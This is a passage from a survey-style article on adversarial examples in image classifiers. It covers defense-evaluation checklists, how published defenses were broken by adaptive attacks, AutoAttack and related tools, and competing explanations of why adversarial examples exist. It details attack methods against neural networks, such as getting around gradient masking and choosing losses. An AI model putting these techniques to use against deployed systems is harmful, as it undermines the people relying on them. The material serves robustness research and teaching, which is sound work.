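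The two defenses that survived both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. The other defense kept 15% at about half that limit, close to the 16% its designers had claimed, but Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% at that smaller limit. In his talk, Carlini listed adversarial training as the first class of effective defenses and left the second blank.

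He also used a comparison with cryptography to put the success in perspective. A cipher might leave an attacker a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success, and cryptographers would call it broken if the chance rose to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a good defense lets the attacker succeed about half the time, and researchers call it broken when the attacker always succeeds. Carlini concluded that the field resembled cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

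The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* formally defines obfuscated gradients, divides them into the same three kinds, and then retells the ICLR case.

### A checklist for testing defenses

Carlini's advice in the talk drew on *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide he had written with eight others, including Athalye, Goodfellow and Mądry. The guide starts from the problem that failed attacks cannot prove robustness. Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

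They therefore ask designers to change sides once a defense is finished and try as hard as they can to break it. Most of the specific checks compare two results that should stand in a known order. If the order is wrong, the attack has a fault, and its failure says nothing about the defense. The main items are these:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and can change. | Without a threat model, no experiment could show that the claim is false. |
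| Attack the whole defense, with a loss that suits it. | Real attackers will adapt to every part of it. |
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs. | A defense that causes many ordinary errors may not be worth having. |
| Do not rely on FGSM. | Its inventors meant it to illustrate how linear networks are, and many defenses stop it without stopping stronger attacks. |
| Check that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks. | More steps should not make an attack weaker. If they do, the search is probably stuck. |
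| Double the number of steps. | If the attack then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early. |
| Raise the limit ε. | Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so success should never fall. |
| Remove the limit altogether. | The attacker could then swap in a picture of something else, so the attack should succeed 100% of the time. |
| Try attacks that use no gradients, and random noise. | If these find errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient is misleading. |
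| Fix any random choices in the defense, then attack it. | If the attack still fails, the randomness was not what stopped it, and the attack is probably faulty. |
| Attack the same network without the defense. | If this fails too, something other than the defense is getting in the way. |
| Combine the results of all attacks image by image. | An attacker needs only one attack to work on each image. |
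| Release the code and the trained network. | Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as testing them. |

Combining attack results image by image can greatly lower the measured robust accuracy. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. If the designers report the attacks separately, they list 50% accuracy under each. But an attacker who tries both on every image always succeeds, so the robust accuracy is 0%.

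Readers can also apply a version of the unlimited-attack check without running an experiment. If every pixel may change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into the same solid gray. No classifier can do better than guessing on such pictures, so a paper that reports high accuracy at that limit must have used a faulty attack.

Carlini gave much the same list in his talk, with a few additions. He asked for more than 100 steps of gradient descent, and wondered on the slide whether it should be 1,000. He also warned that a "hold out" set is not an adaptive attack. Saving an existing attack for a final test, as researchers save data in ordinary machine learning, is not enough, because an attack built for other defenses may fail against a new one for reasons that an attacker could easily fix.

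The first item on the guide's list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues expected some useless defenses to pass every check and knew that some of the best ones did not. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows what they were worried about in an appendix that postdates the guide and answers each check briefly in turn. Under the request for a precise threat model, the appendix states that the defense has no detector or denoiser and does not obfuscate gradients, which describes the defense but not the attacker.

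### Thirteen later defenses

Hardly any defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the defenses themselves had improved. They chose thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to cover a variety of ideas and reported on all of them. Most of the thirteen papers included adaptive attacks, but at least two did not.

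Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, although some lost only part of their accuracy. These are six of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
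| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The perturbation limit was about 8/255 for every defense except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01. The mixup result is worse than it looks, because the underlying network had 42.5% accuracy without the defense. ME-Net's accuracy ended up below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network.

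Ensemble diversity combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong labels. Its designers had tested it using PGD with only ten steps. Making each step three times as large cut the accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Three runs from different starting points brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, removed the rest. Most of the apparent robustness had come from stopping the attack early, and doubling the number of steps, as the guide advises, would have revealed this.

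A defense based on error-correcting codes failed the test with gray pictures, because its designers had reported almost 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. They had also taken the shape of their accuracy curve as evidence that the defense did not hide gradients, but their program took logarithms in a way that made the gradient numerically unstable. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps, ordinary gradient attacks worked.

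k-Winners-Take-All is a deliberate staircase. Each layer of the network keeps its largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the input can switch many units on or off. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near one image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step, which smooths out the jumps much as measuring over a wider span does in the one-dimensional example.

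Other failures were unrelated to gradients, such as a poorly chosen loss in the test of asymmetrical adversarial training. This defense uses a separate detector to score the image for each label, then picks the label with the highest score. The designers' adaptive attack maximized the highest score among the wrong labels, but it could do so by raising all the scores equally, which would leave the answer unchanged. Even a perfect search for the highest loss might therefore find no successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right. They instead maximized the lead of one chosen wrong label over the others, trying each wrong label in turn.

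A detector called "The Odds are Odd" relied on patterns produced by particular attacks. It adds noise to an image and checks how much the network's scores change. PGD tends to produce images that the network classifies with unusual confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest perturbation produce images that a little noise pushes back to the right label. The detector could detect both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image with a different label. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector detected none of the altered images, although its designers had claimed to detect 71.4%.

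None of these attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way researchers had learned to test, and held earlier papers about broken defenses, including some of their own, partly responsible. Those papers usually presented only the attack that finally worked, so readers copied the attack without learning how to find one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote the 2020 paper as a tutorial. For each defense, they explain the design and invite readers to stop and think about how they would attack it. They then go through the first guesses, the failed attempts and the final attack, and end with exercises. For twelve of the thirteen defenses, the designers confirmed the results.

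### AutoAttack

If designers often test badly, one remedy is to choose the attacks for them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, which has no settings for the user to adjust. A model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients.

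Both versions of PGD adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far.

One of them also uses a new loss. The usual loss has a weakness that a network can exploit by accident. Suppose that the scores for three labels are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct label has the 5. The network gives it a probability of about 0.87. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of each wrong label is now below 10⁻⁸⁶. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds that to zero, and the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein divide the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

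loss = −(correct label's score − best wrong label's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the original scores this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for the multiplied ones −200/400, which is also −0.5.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defenses that make random choices. For 48 of them, they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One MNIST defense dropped from 64.25% to zero, while Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%. For the remaining network, the AutoAttack result was within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy, which its designers had measured by restarting PGD 180 times.

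### Tools for finding faulty attacks

AutoAttack gives a number but mostly does not explain why an attack failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned parts of the guide into software that does. The team included Carlini as well as Biggio and Roli. Their program watches an attack as it runs and raises a flag in six situations:

- The gradient is zero or missing.
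- The loss jumps around when the input moves very slightly.
- The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different image.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
- The attack fooled a stand-in for the defended network but not the network itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

The third flag exposed a mistake in the four most popular Python libraries for adversarial examples. Their versions of PGD returned the last image they had reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. Some defenses had therefore been credited with stopping attacks that had succeeded. Biggio still showed this error to a security audience in his 2025 keynote.

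Pintor and colleagues tried the program on seven defenses, most of which had tests already known to be wrong, using 100 images for each. Following its flags, they reduced the accuracy of defensive distillation, an early defense that makes a network's scores extreme, from 95% to 1%, and that of k-Winners-Take-All from 67% to 9%. The program correctly raised no flags for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

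Pintor and colleagues also checked six more recent defenses, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. Against each one, the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack failed on some images even with no limit on the size of the change, so they called the published evaluations unreliable. These failures are a fair reason to test the networks again, but they don't show how much lower the accuracy should be. The check used only ten images per network, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well close to it.

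Inventors of new attacks also have a reason to choose favorable tests, so *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations. It ran each on the same networks with the same maximum number of calculations. For every image, it recorded the smallest perturbation with which each attack succeeded, and used the smallest found by any attack as the standard.

Suppose that the best known perturbations for two images have sizes 1 and 4, and that a new attack needs 2 and 4. The averages are 2.5 and 3. AttackBench measures how far each average lies below the largest of the best known sizes, here 4, and divides one distance by the other:

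(4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.67

A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best result on every image. That best result comes only from the attacks tested so far, so a score can fall when somebody adds a better one. Cinà and colleagues found that very few attacks beat the rest. They also found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack could give quite different results, so even a tester who picks the right attack can get a wrong answer because of the library they use.

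### Can anyone standardize a skilled attacker?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no tool will ever be able to test defenses comprehensively, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is not robust. An adaptive attack has to come from a person who has studied the defense and found its weak point. Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the tester's skill. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All reported 50%, while Tramèr and colleagues reported 0.16% for the same network. A reader who sees one defense at 50% and another at 40% cannot tell whether the first is more robust or its tester was less imaginative.

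Croce and Hein accept that AutoAttack is not the strongest possible attack. They want it to be the minimum test for every new defense because it tests them all in the same way and needs no expertise. Their results support this, since AutoAttack, without any adaptation, did better than the designers' own attacks on nearly every network, including some from papers that had tried to follow the 2019 guide.

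AutoAttack is less convincing as a final test. Croce and Hein used it on four defenses that Tramèr and colleagues also attacked with handmade methods. On two of them, the handmade attacks succeeded completely and AutoAttack only partly. It left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, although the two teams may have tested slightly different versions. AutoAttack also can't deal directly with defenses that reject suspicious inputs. Pintor and colleagues, who wanted to automate as much as possible, also concluded that adapting the loss to a defense is hard to automate.

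The two kinds of test can be used together, because a successful attack can only lower the estimate of a network's accuracy. RobustBench, which listed more than 120 defenses according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), uses AutoAttack to compare defenses and lets anyone with a better attack correct a defense's score. These corrections depend on someone making the effort, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was one paper retesting defenses for every ten that proposed them. A defense that nobody has attacked by hand keeps its AutoAttack score, and designers who develop their methods against a public test may end up with networks that suit that test.

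Only a proof can give a robustness result that doesn't depend on the tester's skill. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and its designers had trained it to make proofs possible. Its certified accuracy was 93.32%, so even a perfect attacker could lower its accuracy by at most another 0.64 percentage points. Certified results are much weaker on CIFAR-10, so estimates there still depend on the attackers' skill.

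## What students are told about why adversarial examples exist

Attacks and proofs measure how often a network fails, but they don't explain why a change too small to see can make it fail. Lecturers give students several explanations, which place the fault in the network, the amount of training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or the photographs themselves. Most of these explanations could be true together.

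In the notes for his 2018 MIT lecture, Mądry tells students not to be surprised by adversarial examples, because the goal of ordinary training does not account for an opponent. This explains why training does not remove adversarial examples, but not why they exist in the first place.

### Linearity in many dimensions

The MIT notes first give the explanation that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, that networks behave almost linearly over short distances and tiny changes to many pixels add up. In a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, changing every input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by only about 0.01. With only 100 inputs, the worst change would be ten times as effective as a random one instead of a hundred times, so an attacker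 has a greater advantage over random noise in larger images.

The best evidence for the linear explanation is that FGSM, which treats the network as linear, often works in a single step. It even works on pure noise. The MIT notes reproduce a set of random patterns that a CIFAR-10 network labeled as airplanes after one such step.

Linearity cannot be the whole cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples lie where the network is not close to linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The classifier of zeros and ones in Kolter and Mądry's notes is also a counterexample, because it was exactly linear yet resisted nearly all attacks after retraining with a penalty on its weights. Robustness depends on which weights the classifier learns, and linearity alone doesn't explain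 why ordinary training produces fragile ones.

### Too little data

In the last part of their 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Kolter showed that adversarially trained networks overfit. Their accuracy under attack was much higher on training images than on test images, while an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images differed little between training and test. The usual remedies for overfitting did not seem to help.

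Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, including Mądry, had offered a reason earlier that year. They proved that for some kinds of data, training a robust classifier takes far more examples than training an accurate one. Mądry gives the exact statement in the slides for a later talk. For a particular distribution of inputs with d values each, a single labeled example is enough to reach over 99% accuracy. But any method needs on the order of √d examples to find a classifier that does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

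Schmidt and colleagues used two overlapping clouds of points, and an example with d = 10,000 shows the effect. In class +1, each value averages either 0.2 or −0.2, in a fixed pattern, and in class −1 the pattern is reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides the pattern in any single value. A simple classifier takes one example of class +1 and uses its values as weights. On a new example of that class, the matching patterns contribute

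10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 400

to the score, and the noise typically moves it by only about 100. The classifier is therefore nearly always right. But its weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute size of about 0.8. An attacker who moves every value by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.8 = 800, and the classifier is nearly always wrong.

Averaging 100 examples shrinks the noise in the weights to a tenth. The weights' average absolute size falls to about 0.2, so the same attack lowers the score by only 200 points and the classifier still gives the right answer. The theorem is stronger than this example because it rules out every method of learning from too few examples, not just averaging.

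CIFAR-10 networks later improved when trained on millions of synthetic images, which fits the explanation well. But the theorem concerns artificial data and can't be used to predict how many photographs a classifier needs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is about 55, far below the 50,000 training images available. Ilyas and colleagues add that in Schmidt's model, an adversarial example carries no useful information about the class it imitates unless the attack is too strong for any classifier to resist. In their own experiments, adversarial examples did carry such information.

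### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) argued that even unlimited data might not help against adversarial examples. In ordinary training, as Mądry and Kolter put it on a slide, "all correlation is good correlation". A network can combine many weak clues into a very accurate prediction, but an attacker can reverse all of those clues at once.

In a small model of the conflict, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of 900 weak features has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches y only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign matches y about 99.9% of the time.

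An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from each weak feature, which moves their average from 0.1y to −0.1y. A classifier that uses only the sign of that average drops from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature shrinks at most from 1 to 0.8 in size and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 90% accuracy.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier receives an input with a strong feature of +1 and a weak average near −0.1. This could be an unaltered example of class −1 with a misleading strong feature, or an attacked example of class +1 with a correct one. It has to give both the same answer. To do better than 90% on unaltered inputs, the classifier must label this input −1, but then it fails on the attacked ones, which are nine times as common. In this model, a classifier with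 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 9% robust accuracy.

The best evidence from photographs that accuracy and robustness conflict is that adversarial training consistently lowers ordinary accuracy. But the theorem proves only that such a conflict can exist. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. On data like that, the conflict would come from the training method. Experiments on CIFAR-10 can't easily show whether the conflict comes from the data or the training method, because nobody knows the best robust accuracy possible on that dataset.

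### Spheres, noise and ordinary errors

Other researchers trace adversarial examples to the ordinary mistakes that every classifier makes. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied how classifiers tell apart two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In such a space, unlike in ordinary space, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any line that cuts it in half.

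When data lie on a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier has to be almost perfect before it becomes even moderately robust. For example, if a classifier is wrong on one point in a thousand on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.14 from the nearest error, even when all the errors sit together in one round cap. Any other arrangement brings the errors closer on average. Cutting the error rate to one in a million increases the distance to the cap only to about 0.21.

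The argument is a proof, but it depends on how the data are distributed, and photographs do not fill a sphere evenly. Ilyas and colleagues object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard photo datasets, which a strict geometric barrier would prevent.

In 2019 Nic Ford, Gilmer and colleagues connected adversarial examples to errors on images with random noise. The link is easiest to calculate when the boundary between two labels is flat. If a classifier makes a mistake 1% of the time when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every value of a 224 by 224 color image, the boundary must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, at an L2 distance of 0.23. The noise has a length of about 39, roughly 170 times that distance. A network can therefore classify an image correctly 99% of the time under heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny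 change in the right direction.

Mądry's MIT notes warn students against blaming adversarial examples on poor robustness to noise, because random noise seldom fools a network. The calculation weakens that warning, since the argument holds even if failures are rare. Training with random noise also makes networks more robust to attacks, which supports the connection. But as Ilyas and colleagues say, the noise argument doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise.

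### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues put the cause in the data. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels of +1 and −1, f is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made y f(x) as small as Δ allows:

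the average of [ the minimum over δ in Δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the input can reverse its correlation with that label. One example is the average of many weakly predictive features in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Ilyas and colleagues claim that photographs contain many useful, non-robust features. Networks learn them because they improve accuracy, and attackers fool the networks by reversing them.

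They tested this by editing the training data. In the first experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the numbers it computes (its activations) in the layer just before the output. For each training image x, they started from another image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x. They gave the new image x's label. Features that the robust network did not use came from the random starting image, so they were unrelated to the label.

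Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. These are the accuracies, with attacks limited by L2 size:

| Training | Unaltered | Attack, 0.25 | Attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
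| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the altered images produced a partly robust network, so the training method can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues checked the result with up to 2,500 steps of PGD. This approach doesn't replace robust training, though, because building the images requires a network that is already robust, and the new network recovers only part of the first one's robustness.

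### Training on images with the wrong labels

In the second, more famous experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then saved the image with that label. An image that looked like a dog to people might now be labeled "cat", and every label looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

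In one version they chose each wrong label at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one on the list. They also ran both versions on a simplified form of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and crabs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
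| Attacked images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A person who learned the shifted labels from what the pictures show would score zero, because they would call every dog by the next label on the list. The new network could have learned the correct labels only from the perturbations. If the perturbations had exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real photographs from them.

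The same idea explains transfer, since different networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

For a mathematical version, they used two clouds of points with means μ and −μ. Suppose that the clouds differ in two directions. In the first, μ is 1 and the variance is 1; in the second, μ is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01. Both directions are equally informative, since the mean is one standard deviation from zero in each, but an attacker has to move a typical point only a tenth as far to reverse the second. The best ordinary classifier divides each mean by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 10. Robust training keeps the means but replaces each variance v with

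v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier has nearly stopped favoring the fragile direction.

### The 2019 Distill discussion

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that nobody had failed to reproduce the paper's experiments. Two of the commenters who reproduced them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first.

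Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random labels. Random labels are unrelated to what an image shows, but the attack moves even robust features slightly toward the new label, and a network could learn from those small changes. Goh trained a classifier on ten robust features alone and got 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so robust features may explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, the ImageNet result.) With shifted labels, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance. There the robust features point strongly to the wrong class, and the attack's small changes can't reverse that, so the 43.7% result is better evidence than the higher 63.3%.

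Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples of a different kind. His attack pushed one network toward a wrong label while pushing ten similar networks toward the right one, so it had to avoid any feature that the networks shared. He compared it with PGD on CIFAR-10, using a limit of 8/255:

| Result | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
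| Fools a freshly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the shifted set, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the same network, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His examples fooled their target as reliably as PGD's, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the correct labels. Adversarial examples that exploit the quirks of a single network are therefore common too, and PGD happens to find features that networks share. His PGD results also limit the original claim. A new network trained on PGD's examples learned more from what the pictures show than from the perturbations, except with a large L2 limit. There it learned more from the perturbations, scoring 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones.

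Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a network on 10,000 images until it memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

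A third comment, by Eric Wallace, compared the experiment to other cases of learning from wrong labels. Wallace trained networks on another network's mistakes, or on its outputs for unrelated pictures, and they also did well on real test images. On this reading, a new network copies what an old one learned. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that this is their own hypothesis in different words. A new network can learn from an old one to label green pictures "frog", but it will do well on real photographs only if that rule is useful there.

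Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also narrowed their claims in *Discussion and Author Responses*, to less than the original paper's title implies. They say they never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the data are the only cause. They argue that fixing bugs will not be enough while useful but fragile features remain. The experiments support this more modest claim well.

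### The explanations in the classroom

Ilyas and Tsipras revised Mądry's MIT notes, but the notes still explain adversarial examples by linearity and the mismatch between training and expectations, and don't mention non-robust features. Mądry's later talk is built around non-robust features. He replaces "dog" and "cat" with the nonsense words "tap" and "toc" so that students see the task without any prior idea of what an animal looks like, as a network does. A faint pattern that predicts "toc" is then as useful as a pair of ears. He then presents the mislabeled-image experiment, which reached 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 dogs and cats. His closing slides attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features without mentioning the bugs that Nakkiran had found.

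Students can run a version of the experiment themselves in a notebook from *Adversarial examples and human-ML alignment (MIT BCS tutorial)* (Santurkar and Tsipras, 2020). They train a linear classifier on cats and airplanes, attack the training images, keep the ones that fool the classifier and store them under the wrong labels. Before training a second classifier on these images, they have to say what a person would learn from them. According to the notebook, the second classifier gets over 70% of unaltered test images right.

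The exercise has two weaknesses. First, a cell meant to show the second classifier's predictions "to be sure" actually calls the first classifier, which had correct labels. A student who doesn't notice will see convincing predictions from the wrong model. (Replacing `linear_net` with `adv_net` in that cell fixes it.) Second, the result is less surprising because the classifier is linear. Its gradient points along the same line for every image, so the attack adds or subtracts essentially one pattern, the first classifier's weights, which the second classifier can copy directly. In the *Distill* replies, Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that a few labeled points can reveal a linear classifier completely, but argue that deep networks are different. The deep-network experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the exercise.

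In later exercises, students consider what the features mean for explaining a network's decisions. They plot the gradient for each pixel, which looks like noise for an ordinary network, then average it over many noisy copies of the image to get a cleaner picture. Santurkar and Tsipras ask whether averaging has fixed the explanation or concealed features that the network relies on.

In their 2021 slide deck *Adversarial Attacks*, Hamm and Mehra draw a network's decision boundary slightly out of line with the true one and place adversarial examples in the gap. They call this a generalization problem, cite the work on noise, and add "Other views exist too" without naming any there.

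Later in the deck, Hamm and Mehra present another view, in which photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel patterns. An attack can move an image along the surface, to another realistic picture, or off it, to a pattern that no camera would produce. They conclude that attacks along the surface are the generalization problem and that typical adversarial examples lie off it. Their first diagram therefore fits attacks along the surface, the less typical kind. They also report that training against one kind doesn't protect against the other, and students who stopped at the first diagram would miss this practical point.

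### Superposition

In a newer explanation, drawn from research on the inner workings of networks, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have dimensions. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly and most features are absent from most images. Storing features this way is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it.

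Suppose a feature for cat ears overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and a signal for ears below 0.3 has no effect on the network. An ordinary image might fully activate two of the 50, which adds only 0.2. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.1 each adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network detects ears that aren't there. The attacker can repeat this at every layer. The perturbation looks like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

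Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer increases superposition, and across 30 such networks vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

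In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They took versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted each with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features on a long list. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the number of active features in the last layer they measured from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

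This measure of superposition is indirect, because a robust network may have simpler activations just from ignoring fine detail, and simpler activations would be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis cannot change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changes, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. They suggest that superposition could also explain the mislabeled-image experiment, since a perturbation would contain pieces of many useful features, but they did not test this.

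### More data, different features or a cost

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is a reason to use more data, and so is the large gap between training and test accuracy under attack. Nakkiran's black and white images suggest first trying two easier steps, correcting wrong labels and stopping training before the network memorizes them.

Neither step removes useful, fragile features, and a better ordinary network might even use them more fully. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a student has to control which features the network can use. Adversarial training makes features useless if they change too much within Δ, and training with heavy noise obscures faint patterns. Both require the student to decide which changes should not matter, so choosing Δ means specifying what people care about in an image.

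If Tsipras and colleagues' model is right, making a network robust means accepting lower ordinary accuracy, which is worthwhile only if attacks are likely enough. On data like Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, a network can be robust only if its error rate is close to zero. If superposition is the cause, a robust network can store fewer features, because it has to keep them apart. Gorton and Lewis think this tradeoff would be unavoidable, but a larger network could recover some of the lost capacity. That would fit Mądry and colleagues' finding that their smallest networks learned nothing under adversarial training. The linearity explanation is the least useful in practice, since making networks less linear has not made them robust.

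A student can start with adversarial training without deciding which explanation is right, but the explanations become useful when training stalls. If the network withstands attacks on its training images but not on test images, more data is the obvious thing to try. If the network fails even on the training images, more data is unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to try a larger network or a smaller perturbation set Δ.

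## Tutorials on language model attacks at NLP conferences

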